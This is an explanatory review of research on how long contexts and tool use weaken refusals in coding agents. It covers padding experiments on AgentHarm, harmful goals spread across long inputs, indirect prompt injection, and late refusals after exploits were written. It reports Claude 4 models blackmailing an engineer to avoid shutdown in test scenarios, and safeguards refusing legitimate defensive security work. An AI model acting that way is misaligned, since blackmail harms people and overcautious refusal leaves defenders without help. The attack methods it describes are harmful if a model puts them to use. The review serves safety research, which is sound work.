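# Safety degradation in code-generating agents from long contexts and tool use

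## How coding agents work and what refusal training covers

A coding agent is a large language model that works in a loop, reading files, writing code, running commands and receiving the results. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two well-known examples. The model only produces text. Software called the scaffold (or "harness") supplies the tools, carries out the actions the model specifies and keeps the session history.

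Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and for years they did most of that training on chats between a person and the model. A coding agent's input can be very long, strangers may have written much of it, and the agent's output includes commands that change things on a computer. Safety degradation means that a model behaves less safely in these conditions than in a short chat.

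### One bug fix, step by step

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, part of the Claude Code documentation, walks through a small repair and gives the size of each item in tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The user asks for a fix to a bug that gives people an "unauthorised" error after the application renews their login, and this request takes 45 tokens.

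The scaffold sends this request to the model together with some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that the scaffold carries out. The first call is to read the main login file. The scaffold opens the file, adds its 2,400 tokens to the session and sends the whole session back to the model. The model makes further calls to read three more files and search the codebase, then writes a diagnosis that the application cancels an old login token too early. It edits the login file, adds a test that would catch the bug, and calls the scaffold to run the test suite. The test output adds another 1,200 tokens to the session. The tests pass, so the model writes a short summary for the user.

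The loop ends because that summary contains no tool call. If a test had failed, the error message would have led to another round of reading and editing. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents doesn't limit the number of rounds by default, according to the company's *How the agent loop works*.

The model keeps no memory between steps. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that Codex sends the whole history with each new request, so the old input is an exact prefix of the new one. A single user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. A sentence that enters the history at the third step is therefore still in the model's input at the fortieth, unless the session outgrows the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, including output. The scaffold then replaces older history with a summary (compaction), and early instructions can be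 lost.

### Who wrote what the model reads

By the end of the login repair, the session holds 19,685 tokens, about a tenth of the 200,000-token window in the walkthrough. Anthropic calls its counts "representative", so the proportions matter more than the exact numbers.

| Author | Content | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, during the session | The request | 45 | 0.2% |
| The user and colleagues, beforehand | Preferences, project conventions, rules for certain files | 2,790 | 14% |
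| Anthropic and the makers of add-ons | System prompt, details of the machine, names of tools and skills | 5,050 | 26% |
| The model | Notes from earlier sessions, diagnosis, edits, summary | 2,880 | 15% |
| Whoever wrote the project's code | Four files and the search results | 7,500 | 38% |
| Programs that the scaffold ran | Test output, reports from a code formatter | 1,420 | 7% |

The original request makes up about one part in four hundred of the agent's context. The largest share is code, and in many projects outsiders wrote some of it. Other repairs bring in more outside text. In an example from *How Coding Agents Are Changing Application Risk* (2026) by HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, an agent fixing a misused programming interface may consult the repository, search public documentation and read a GitHub issue before it changes the code. Almost anyone can write a GitHub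 issue on a public project.

Scaffolds label the text they give the model. In OpenAI's system, each message has a role, and Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But these roles are only labels on text in the same context window, so the model must have learned to give them weight.

### What refusal training teaches

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of refusal training. Researchers at Anthropic hired crowdworkers to converse with a model. Some workers asked for help with purely text-based tasks, such as editing a document. Others tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. At each step the worker saw two replies. Workers in the first group picked the more helpful one, and workers in the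 second picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores replies, and then trained the assistant to earn high scores. The assistant learned to help with most requests and to politely decline harmful ones. Each item in this data is a prompt and a pair of responses, according to a follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), and includes no repository or command line.

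This suited the chat products of the time, because any harm the model does in a chat is in its reply, and a person can judge a reply by reading it.

Even in chat, refusal training has a weakness because it relies on how malicious a request sounds. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a question about setting off pyrotechnics, both asking for the same information. The model refused the version that hinted at bad intent and fully answered the neutral one. Requests for code are often similarly neutral. For example, a function that encrypts every file in a folder could be part of a backup tool or ransomware.

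Yuan and colleagues replaced refusal training with a method that scores the answer, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5. The reward is

r = h × s,

where s runs from 0 (a severe breach of the safety policy) to 1 (full compliance with it), and h, also from 0 to 1, measures helpfulness. A very helpful answer that breaks the policy outright earns 1 × 0 = 0. A safe answer that offers a partial alternative might earn 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the model does better to help as far as the policy allows. In their experiments this made answers to ambiguous requests safer. Both scores, however, depend on the prompt and the final response. An agent can do its damage in the tool calls between the two, and then sign off with a harmless summary.

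Anthropic has described the same gap in its own training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the environments used to teach the Claude 4 models harmlessness were chats without tool calls. Anthropic's shorter version of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, explains that most of the baseline environments in their later experiments had no system prompt and put a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt (wording meant to get around a model's safety training) in the user's message. Chat-based training had been enough for chat but not for agents. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models with tools sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on patterns from its original training text where safety training gives it too little guidance. Anthropic has since widened the training, so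 results for models of that generation may not hold for newer ones.

### Three kinds of failure

Refusal training teaches a model to decline when a user asks for something harmful. A user might ask a coding agent, for example, to write a password stealer or to finish one that somebody else began.

Agents are also exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user puts instructions into content the agent reads. Suppose the user asks for the login repair, and the agent opens a GitHub issue in which someone has planted instructions to do something else. Nothing is wrong with the user's request, so the agent should not refuse it. It should fix the bug and ignore the planted text.

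An agent can also cause harm when nobody intends any. While fixing the same login bug, it might push its repair straight to the live site or use a credential it found in a settings file, without the user's authorisation for either. Some of these mistakes are easy to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the model edits it, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that these copies cannot reverse actions on remote databases or deployments.

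A model may avoid one of these failures but be prone to another, so a single safety score for an agent is hard to interpret. Developers already treat the failures separately to some extent. Anthropic's *Best practices* describes a classifier that reviews Claude Code's commands, and it lists "scope escalation" and "hostile-content-driven actions" as different things to block.

### How researchers count failures

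The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the compliance rate is the share that it goes along with. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in the harmful result a study has defined. Each study writes its own definition, so the same percentage can mean different things in two papers.

The gaps between these measures can be wide. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, asked coding agents for malicious programs and then checked the responses in stages. Their averages for seven models, with each agent starting in an empty folder, work out as follows for 100 requests:

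- The agent complies with 61. It refuses the other 39, or its answer is unclear.
- Of the 61 responses, 3 contain nothing the judge considers harmful. An agent can agree to help and then write a teaching template.
- That leaves 58 harmful responses, an attack success rate of 58%. In 6 of them the code has syntax errors.
- Of the remaining 52, 25 fail to start or stop with an error. The other 27 run to the end.

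The same set of responses has a compliance rate of 61% and a rate of 27% for malicious code that runs. Neither rate measures the true level of danger, because a program that runs without an error may still not do what its author wanted, and a skilled attacker could fix some of the programs that fail.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, point out that the refusal rate counts an agent that declines at once the same as one that declines after it has already called some tools. They also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals they saw with very long inputs.

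### What a claim of degradation needs

Measuring safety degradation requires giving the same model the same harmful requests while changing only the length of the input, the tools or the surrounding content. If an agent refuses 60% of harmful requests, that figure is not enough to show degradation, even if a different model refused 90% of different requests in chat.

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024) tested whether the refusals that developers train into models for chat carry over to agents that operate a web browser. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time when researchers gave the request directly to the browser agent. The cause of this gap is harder to determine because moving from chat to a browser changes several things at once: the model gets new instructions,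 a set of tools, the text of web pages and an order to act. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates some of these changes. It found that much of the change in refusals appeared once the model had a tool available, before anyone told it to use the tool.

Length is easier to isolate. Hadeliya and colleagues kept the model and the task fixed and added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of filler. They also ran harmless versions of the tasks. Without that check, a model that had lost the ability to finish any task would look safer because it completed fewer harmful ones.

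Researchers already had reason to expect problems with long inputs. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues found that models use information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in between. "Context rot" is a looser and more recent name for the general decline in a model's performance as its input grows. Anthropic warns Claude Code users in its *Best practices* that performance falls as the context window fills, and that the model may start "forgetting" earlier instructions. The early research mostly concerned recall and accuracy, and very little was known about how input length affects an agent's refusals when Hadeliya and colleagues began their work.

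## Filler text in an agent's context: the AgentHarm padding experiment

The first signs that long inputs weaken safety training came from models answering in text, without tools. Many-shot prompting, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, used long context windows to get past refusals in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, according to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). The benchmark *LongSafety* (2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words, and most of the models responded safely less than 55% of the time.

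In December 2025, Hadeliya and colleagues added filler text to AgentHarm, an existing set of harmful agent tasks, and tested four models on it.

### How AgentHarm scores an agent

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task needs two to eight tools, usually in a fixed order because the result of one call feeds into the next. In one task, the agent must find a forger and order a fake passport. The tools are simulated, so the search tool returns a fixed list of invented sites and the email tool reports success without sending anything. This makes the benchmark safe to run but the tasks easier than their real equivalents.

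Every harmful task has a benign version on the same topic. In the benign version of the passport task, the agent has to find the right consulate and email it about a lost passport. The two versions need similar skills.

The harm score comes from a rubric, a list of checks that the researchers wrote by hand for each task. In the fake passport task, a program checks whether the agent called all the necessary tools, called them in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for a passport. Agents get partial credit for passing some checks, and the harm score is the average over all tasks.

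A second judge, also a language model, decides whether the agent refused. It reads all of the agent's messages, because some agents call several tools before they decline.

On short inputs, higher refusal rates went with lower harm scores, as expected. GPT-4o mini refused 22% of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 62.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. The models almost never refused the benign versions. With filler added, a higher refusal rate no longer reliably meant a lower harm score.

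### Adding the filler

Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version of the tasks, which gives detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. They wanted any failures to come from the filler and not from the difficulty of the task. They tried four kinds of filler:

- random tokens, which do not form meaningful text
- fiction in five genres, unrelated to the task
- encyclopaedia articles and textbook passages on the general topic of the task, such as an article about propaganda for a disinformation task
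- other AgentHarm tasks, both harmful and benign, with an instruction to ignore them

The filler ran from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and went before or after the task. Filler after the task separates it from the agent's first action, much as a long series of file reads would.

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5 could not handle 200,000 tokens of filler, so its tests stopped at 150,000. The researchers ran each test with at least three random seeds and had the judges ignore the filler. They used a stronger refusal judge for GPT-5 because it often responded to harmful requests by offering a harmless alternative, which the cheaper judge did not recognise as a refusal.

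### Results for the four models

GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% as the filler grew to 200,000 tokens, while its performance on benign tasks fell by half. The increase in refusals began at around 50,000 tokens for tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities, earlier than for other categories.

Grok 4 Fast, by contrast, refused about 80% of harmful tasks without filler and far fewer with it. The paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the main text describes refusals as halving, which would leave about 40%. Either way, refusals fell by at least half. Grok's performance on benign tasks also collapsed in every category between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

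Both models have context windows of at least a million tokens, but they had serious problems when filler took up a tenth of that space or less. The advertised window is therefore a poor guide to how much text an agent can safely work with.

GPT-5 kept refusing as the filler grew. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed the least of the four. It refused between 10% and 20% of harmful tasks in most categories, whatever the length, and refused none of the disinformation or copyright tasks. In several categories, its harm score rose slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then began to fall.

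The same padding made one model refuse more and another refuse less, and left two roughly unchanged. The results also varied with the kind of filler and its position, again without a consistent pattern. It is therefore risky to generalise from random tokens, which the researchers used for their breakdowns by category but which no real session would contain in bulk.

A later experiment suggests that the content of added text matters. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) put agents through a scripted debugging session in which they had to follow formatting rules, such as never using bullet points. Some sessions also included descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens. Others included slightly longer descriptions of 20 neutral monitoring tools. In the two models that received both, Gemini 2.5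 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the content of the descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the extra rule-breaking. Following a formatting rule differs from refusing a harmful request, and Gamage has not tested whether security rules weaken in the same way. But if refusals do, tests with meaningless filler could understate the effect of real tool descriptions and program output.

### Why fewer refusals need not mean more harm

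A fall in refusals from 80% sounds like a large increase in danger. But an agent also has to be able to carry out the task. If we leave aside the partial credit that agents earn before a late refusal, the harm score is

H = (1 − r) × c,

where r is the share of harmful tasks the agent refuses and c is the average share of checks it passes on the rest.

Suppose an agent refuses 80% of harmful tasks and passes 80% of the checks on the rest. Its harm score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. If filler cuts its refusals to 10% but confuses it so much that it passes only 5% of the checks on the tasks it attempts, its harm score falls to 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, even though it refuses far fewer tasks.

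These are invented numbers, but Grok 4 Fast followed this pattern. Its collapse on benign tasks shows that it had lost the ability to do the work at all. (Grok also refused some benign tasks, so part of its high refusal rate may have been general caution.)

The lost refusals still matter because developers are working to make models more capable with long inputs. If they restore an agent's ability to finish tasks without restoring its refusals, c goes up while r stays low. DeepSeek-V3.1 was already close to this combination, with few refusals and fairly stable performance. Its result is arguably more worrying than Grok's, although it is the least dramatic in the experiment.

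Newer agents can also look safe because they fail to finish their tasks. In *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, GPT-6.1 Sol took a harmful action in 0.2% of runs at high reasoning effort. However, it hit the step limit in 94.7% of high-effort runs, typically after cycling through the same few pages. At low effort, it left 26% of runs unfinished and took a harmful action in 3.6%. The researchers do not count the lower harmful rate as evidence that the high-effort setting is safer.

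Some of GPT-4.1-nano's rise in refusals from 5% to 40% could also have nothing to do with harm. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models long passages about an invented universe and asked harmless questions, some of which contained a false premise. On the false-premise questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer with 2,000 tokens of text but declined 90% of the time with 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000. GPT-4.1-nano may likewise have refused some requests because it had trouble with the longer context, which would fit its falling performance on benign tasks and the researchers' own suspicions about refusals at great length.

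### Refusals that come after the agent has begun

Hadeliya and colleagues also looked at when the agents refused. They called a refusal immediate if the agent declined straight after reading the task, and delayed if it had already called at least one tool. Longer filler increased the proportion of delayed refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

They suggest this happens because many steps in a harmful task look innocent by themselves. An agent may search for information about a person but decline to post a harassing message about them. By the time an agent declines to send private files, it may already have copied them. AgentHarm counts such a run as a refusal but still gives credit for the completed steps, so it can raise both the refusal rate and the harm score.

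*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from coding agents. It tested ten models on 430 security tasks, each with three phases in which the agent had to find and explain a weakness in some code, then write a small demonstration of a reported weakness, and finally write a working exploit. In phases that ended in a refusal, Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before the refusal, and GPT-5.6 Terra used about 367,000. In 12 of these phases, the agent had already left a working demonstration or exploit in its folder.

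Other models refused much sooner. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate in 863 of 865 cases, and GPT-6.1 Terra used about 1,500 tokens on average before a refusal, a tiny fraction of what its predecessor used. Developers therefore seem able to reduce late refusal.

Most of these stops, however, came from outside the model. AI companies run separate filters that monitor a session and can cut it off, and these filters (or an automatic switch to a different model) accounted for 99.5% of the refusals recorded for Anthropic and OpenAI models. Hadeliya and colleagues also accessed their four models through commercial services, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the models' behaviour from the providers' filters, so a refusal rate that changes with context length might reflect a change in either one.

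### Possible explanations

One explanation is that when filler comes after the task, the request is tens of thousands of tokens back, and its harmful wording may have less influence on what the agent does next. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested a version of this idea on models that take in both images and text. The models failed to refuse more often as they made more tool calls, and putting the original request and image back into the context reduced those failures by 7.6% on average. This supports the explanation, but the modest improvement suggests that distance from the request is only part of the problem.

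Distance is also hard to separate from dilution, the shrinking of the harmful request's share of the input. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separates dilution from length, though it studies 15 safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe, rather than agents. The researchers hid a short unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total from about 250 words to about 32,000. On average, the share of unsafe passages the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. The researchers then filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage, so that the input grew but the unsafe share did not. Detection fell only from 85% to 67.5%, so length alone reduced detection somewhat, and dilution reduced it considerably more.

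If an agent's refusals work in a similar way, harmless files and test output would weaken them mainly by outweighing the request. The analogy is limited, though, because the classifiers missed more unsafe text as the input grew, whereas GPT-4.1-nano refused more. A model can also recognise harm and still not refuse. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found that models using tools keep much of their internal information about whether a request is harmful, even as their refusals change.

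Another explanation is that developers do most safety training on short inputs, so training does little to determine how a model behaves on very long ones. This fits the erratic results better than distance does, because it allows for both too much and too little refusal. It could also explain why developers' models differ so much, if some companies included longer examples in their training. But it fits almost any result. A proper test would be to train copies of one model on either short or long safety examples and compare them. Hadeliya and colleagues could not inspect the internals of their models or retrain them, and they say that finding the causes of the lost performance will require models with public weights.

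Researchers also disagree about how much context length alone reduces safety. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) argues that length is a primary cause of safety loss, even when the added text is benign. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that most models still refuse explicit harmful requests in long contexts, but refuse far less often when they must infer the harmful goal. AgentHarm's requests are explicit, and GPT-5's steady refusals match the second paper's finding, but Grok's refusals do not. The effect of length probably depends on the model, so a general figure for safety lost per thousand tokens would not mean much.

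### Limits of the experiment and newer models

All four models date from 2025, and the researchers left out Anthropic's Claude models because of cost. The easy tasks probably overstate the agents' abilities, since an agent that has to plan its own steps could fail with less filler. The filler was added in one block, whereas a coding agent's context builds up call by call. Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge that code and tool logs could have different effects from random tokens or novels. AgentHarm is also not a coding benchmark, so the experiment provides little direct evidence on whether an agent well into its work on a large repository would write malicious software.

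Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the padding experiment on 2026 models. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) ran AgentHarm on a newer group of models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2, but without filler. The models refused between 35% and 94% of harmful tasks, and most refused almost no benign ones. Because refusal rates still vary this widely without filler, a repeat would need to compare each model with its own short-input baseline.

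The closest test on a current coding agent is a small experiment by Saebo and colleagues. They ran GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex on 50 of their security tasks, once with a new session for each of the three phases and once with a single session for all three. In the later phases, the single session gave the agent a longer context, full of relevant work instead of filler.

Refusals hardly changed, with 44 of 150 phases refused in the fresh sessions and 41 of 150 in the carried ones. With carried context, slightly more of them came from the model itself, which declined six phases, up from one, while the provider's filter stopped 35, down from 43.

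The longer context affected the agent's capability more than its refusals. In the exploit phase, the average number of turns fell from 15.2 to 5.3 because the agent could reuse its earlier analysis, and its success rate on risky requests rose by 6 percentage points. Grok 4 Fast had become less capable as its context filled with junk, but here the added text was useful, and the agent became more capable while refusing about as often. The experiment tested one model in one run of 50 tasks, so a difference of three refusals could easily be due to chance.

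## Harmful goals spread across a long input

AgentHarm states every harmful task openly, so the padding experiment tested only how filler affects refusals of openly harmful requests. In a real coding session, often nobody has written the purpose down in one place. The model has to infer it from a ticket, source files and comments, and any harm may become visible only after the model has combined them.

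*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, by Yu Fu and colleagues at two University of California campuses and the International Computer Science Institute, compares how a model responds to a harmful goal stated plainly with how it responds when it has to work out the same goal from a long input.

### The same request, stated or implied

The researchers presented each of 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, in four ways. In the stated condition, the whole request appears somewhere in the input. In the three inferred conditions, which require different amounts of inference, the model can recover the request only by combining several parts of the input. Every input ends with the same neutral question, so the question's wording cannot explain a difference between conditions.

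Each version came in three lengths: no added text, about 16,000 tokens of context, and about 64,000 tokens. The added text came from books and was unrelated to the request. The researchers gave the resulting 1,200 inputs to 15 models.

A language model that had not helped write the inputs found that the parts added up to the original request in 295 of 300 cases. In 161 cases, it found that at least one part hinted at something unsafe, so the models being tested often had a clue before they combined the parts.

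Another language model then compared each answer with the original request and scored it from 1 to 5. Only a 5, which means full compliance, counts as unsafe:

safety ratio = answers scoring 1 to 4 ÷ all answers

The safety ratio counts some answers as safe even though the model didn't refuse. An answer that contains prohibited material but doesn't directly give the user what they asked for scores 4, which counts as safe. A muddled answer from a model that misunderstood the question also counts as safe. The safety ratios therefore make the models look safer than refusal rates would.

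### What inference costs and what length costs

Here are the safety ratios, in per cent, for eight of the models and the average of all 15. The inferred columns show the simplest of the three inferred conditions.

| Model | Stated, no added text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 75 | 82 |
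| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 84 | 79 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 58 | 74 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100 | 100 | 57 | 67 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 68 | 58 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100 | 98 | 91 | 67 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 91 | 27 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55 | 33 | 3 | 2 |
| Average of all 15 | 100 | 95 | 60 | 46 | 45 |

When the input states the request, greater length lowers the average only slightly, from 100% to 95%, and Gemini 3 Flash alone accounts for more than half of that drop.

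With no added text, the average is 60% when the model has to infer the goal, 40 points lower than when the goal is stated. Increasing the input to 64,000 tokens lowers the average by another 15 points when the goal is inferred, but by only 5 when it is stated, which widens the gap to 50 points. Having to infer the goal therefore lowers the average more than the added length does.

Almost all of the loss from length happens in the first 16,000 tokens. A coding agent reaches that length quickly, even on a job as small as the login repair.

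The two more demanding inferred conditions averaged 54% and 52% with no added text, and 41% and 40% at 64,000 tokens, only slightly worse than the simplest inferred condition. They also differ from it in the number of parts, so the results can't separate the effect of deeper reasoning from the effect of combining more parts.

Across all three inferred conditions, Fu and colleagues put the gap at 44 points with no added text and 53 points at both longer lengths, with a margin of about four points either way. They treat the gap as well established but say these margins alone do not prove that it widens with length.

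The averages also hide large differences between models. On short inputs alone, GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, looks slightly safer than GPT-5.2, with safety ratios of 91% and 87%. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b is at 44% and GPT-5.2 at 82%. GPT-5.2 dipped to 75% at the middle length and then recovered, but these changes amount to a handful of requests and could be chance. GPT-oss-120b's drop is not chance, since its safety ratio also fell from 92% to 50% when the researchers repeated the test with all 520 AdvBench requests. On requests from another collection, HarmBench, it fell less, from 92% to 69%, so the size of the length effect depends on the requests as well as the model.

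In the simplest inferred condition, 13 of the 15 models were less safe at 64,000 tokens than with no added text, though three of them lost five points or fewer. The other two, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, became safer.

### Losing the parts or missing the harm

Losing track of parts of a long input would raise a model's safety ratio. A model that can't find the parts of a harmful goal can't work out the goal, and its confused answer counts as safe. Every unsafe answer is therefore evidence that the model put enough of the parts together.

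Fu and colleagues tested this ability by building matching inputs with harmless goals. In the inferred conditions, three models worked out the harmless goal 95% to 100% of the time at every length. GPT-oss-20b, a smaller version of GPT-oss-120b, worked out all of the harmless goals in the most demanding condition at 64,000 tokens, but only 40% of its answers to the harmful ones were safe. Gemini 3 Flash worked out harmless goals just as well, but in the simplest condition only 2% of its answers to harmful ones were safe.

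Since GPT-oss-20b can nearly always recover a harmless goal in this check, most of its safe answers probably reflect caution rather than confusion. The researchers did not run the check on GPT-5.2 or the Claude models, so confusion could contribute a little to their better scores. When a harmless goal was stated plainly, however, GPT-oss-20b found it 95% of the time with no added text but only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens. Some of its near-perfect score on stated harmful requests may therefore come from overlooking them.

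GPT-oss-120b was about equally safe wherever the parts of the harmful goal appeared, although earlier work on long inputs would suggest trouble with material in the middle. The distance between the parts mattered more, at least for this model. In inputs of 16,000 tokens, its safety ratio was 79% with the parts next to each other and 58% with the parts scattered. GPT-oss-20b hardly changed, going from 70% to 67%. GPT-oss-120b may detect harm more easily when the parts are together, but the experiment can't show whether spacing affects how the model retrieves the parts, combines them or judges the result.

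### What more reasoning buys

Some models have a setting for how much reasoning they write before they answer. With GPT-oss-120b, the researchers tried all three levels and averaged the results over the inferred conditions:

| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

More effort improves safety most on long inputs, where the model is least safe. High effort gains almost nothing over medium with no added text, but it gains 23 points at 64,000 tokens. Even so, the model is less safe with high effort and a long input than with low effort and a short one.

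The model's reasoning suggests why more effort helps. At 16,000 tokens and low effort, GPT-oss-20b wrote an average of 311 characters before answering, or about two or three sentences. In 73% of cases it combined the parts without recognising the result as harmful. In another 20% it gave a warning but complied anyway. Only 7% of its answers were safe. Medium effort raised the average to 1,949 characters and the safe share to 60%. High effort doubled the average to 3,884 characters, raised the safe share to 76%, and cut unrecognised harm to 13% of cases.

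This suggests that working out the goal and judging it compete for the same limited amount of reasoning, and that a model at low reasoning effort often works out the goal without going on to judge it. Fu and colleagues are cautious about claiming that this is the cause, because extra reasoning could also change how a model corrects itself or applies its policies. They present reasoning effort as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a defence. Using it as a defence would take a lot of compute in a coding agent, because the agent would need the extra reasoning at every step.

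A plain instruction takes far fewer resources. Adding a system prompt that asked the model to consider whether the combined information could do harm raised the average safety ratio from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2, from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b and from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1. So these models could often detect the harm but did not check for it unprompted. The instruction also led to some extra refusals of harmless but sensitive questions. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.3% to 13.3%, while GPT-4.1's fell slightly.

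These gains are impressive for one instruction, but they may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The instruction describes exactly the problem the test poses, and the rest of the input was at most one long document and one question. An agent's system prompt already contains many other instructions, and the agent also has a task to complete.

Further safety training had more mixed results. The researchers tested SafePATH and STAR-1, two safety-trained versions of the small reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both were safe on every request that stated the harmful goal, compared with 72% for the original model. When the model had to infer the goal, the original was safe 34% of the time, STAR-1 55% and SafePATH 82%. Both safety-trained versions also refused more than a third of a set of harmless prompts, while the original refused 1.6%.

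### Coding agents and technical detail

These experiments tested models in chat, without tools, and with each input arranged around a fixed question. Fu and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to agents. Most AdvBench requests are also not about programming. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of malicious-code test sets, counts 129 of the 520 as requests for executable code.

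Cybercrime and intrusion, the category closest to a coding agent's work, had the worst results. It accounted for 28 of the 100 requests in the main test. Across all models and lengths, 98% of answers to these requests were safe when the input stated the goal and 33% when the model had to infer it. For harassment and bullying, the safest category, 62% were safe when the model had to infer the goal. A plausible reason for the difference is that the steps of a harassment campaign look harmful individually, while many steps in a computer intrusion are also routine administration.

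*When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in coding agents. A request may describe a series of individually legitimate operations without mentioning their combined effect, so the agent has to infer the consequence from the instructions. These requests do not rely on a long input to hide the goal.

The researchers, all at Purdue University, divided cybersecurity into a hierarchy of topics and generated about 2,200 requests across those topics. They removed any explicit statement of intent, then used several language models to judge whether each request was still harmful. They ran nine agents on the requests in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding agents. According to Xu, the set is now one of the OpenHands benchmarks.

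Safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so an agent's score on a narrow test may reflect the choice of topics as much as the agent's safety. This is a reason to test a broad range of topics.

Xu and colleagues also compared having the agent refuse based on the prompt alone with having a guardrail check each step as the agent works. Checking each step caught significantly more harmful cases, though it still missed a non-trivial fraction. This makes sense if the prompt is vague about consequences, because the agent has to turn it into specific commands and files, which are easier to judge. The drawback, as with the delayed refusals in the padding experiment, is that the evidence arrives late.

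A dry run avoids some of that delay. Before the agent acts, its model predicts the actions it would take and their likely results. In the experiments, this recovered a meaningful part of the guardrail's advantage without executing any commands. It resembles the extra reasoning that helped GPT-oss-120b, but focuses on a specific question. Neither approach fully handles users who reveal a task over several messages, since the model can only simulate the part it has received.

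### When defenders make the same request

Better reasoning about consequences may not help an agent tell legitimate cybersecurity work from criminal work, because the consequences can be the same. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses before attackers do. A tester and an attacker may need the same program, so an agent can correctly predict what the program will do and still not know which of them is asking.

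*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a user who claims to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asks Claude Code to test a new login system on a staging site (a copy of a website used for testing). Claude Code declines because it cannot verify the authorisation. The user in this scenario is an attacker, so the refusal is correct, but a real Wikipedia engineer could have sent the same message. According to the paper, agents have no reliable way to tell the two apart. Security professionals can't use an agent that refuses all such work, but an agent that accepts any claim of authority will also help attackers who lie about theirs.

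Current safeguards can block legitimate security work and also fail to stop malicious use. *The story behind the intelligence*, from Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes a growing "safety penalty" for defenders. During a breach in July 2026, the main cloud model at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, refused to analyse the forensic data. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, also from Talos, examines logs left behind by malicious users of AI coding tools and finds that the guardrails gave little protection.

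False alarms also affect measurements of ordinary ability. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents under restricted permissions, cybersecurity refusals by Claude Opus 5 were the largest source of interventions that ended a trial. The refusal message names Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Verifying users outside the session could establish who is asking and whether they have permission, which the agent cannot infer from the request.

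## Rules lost when a session is summarised

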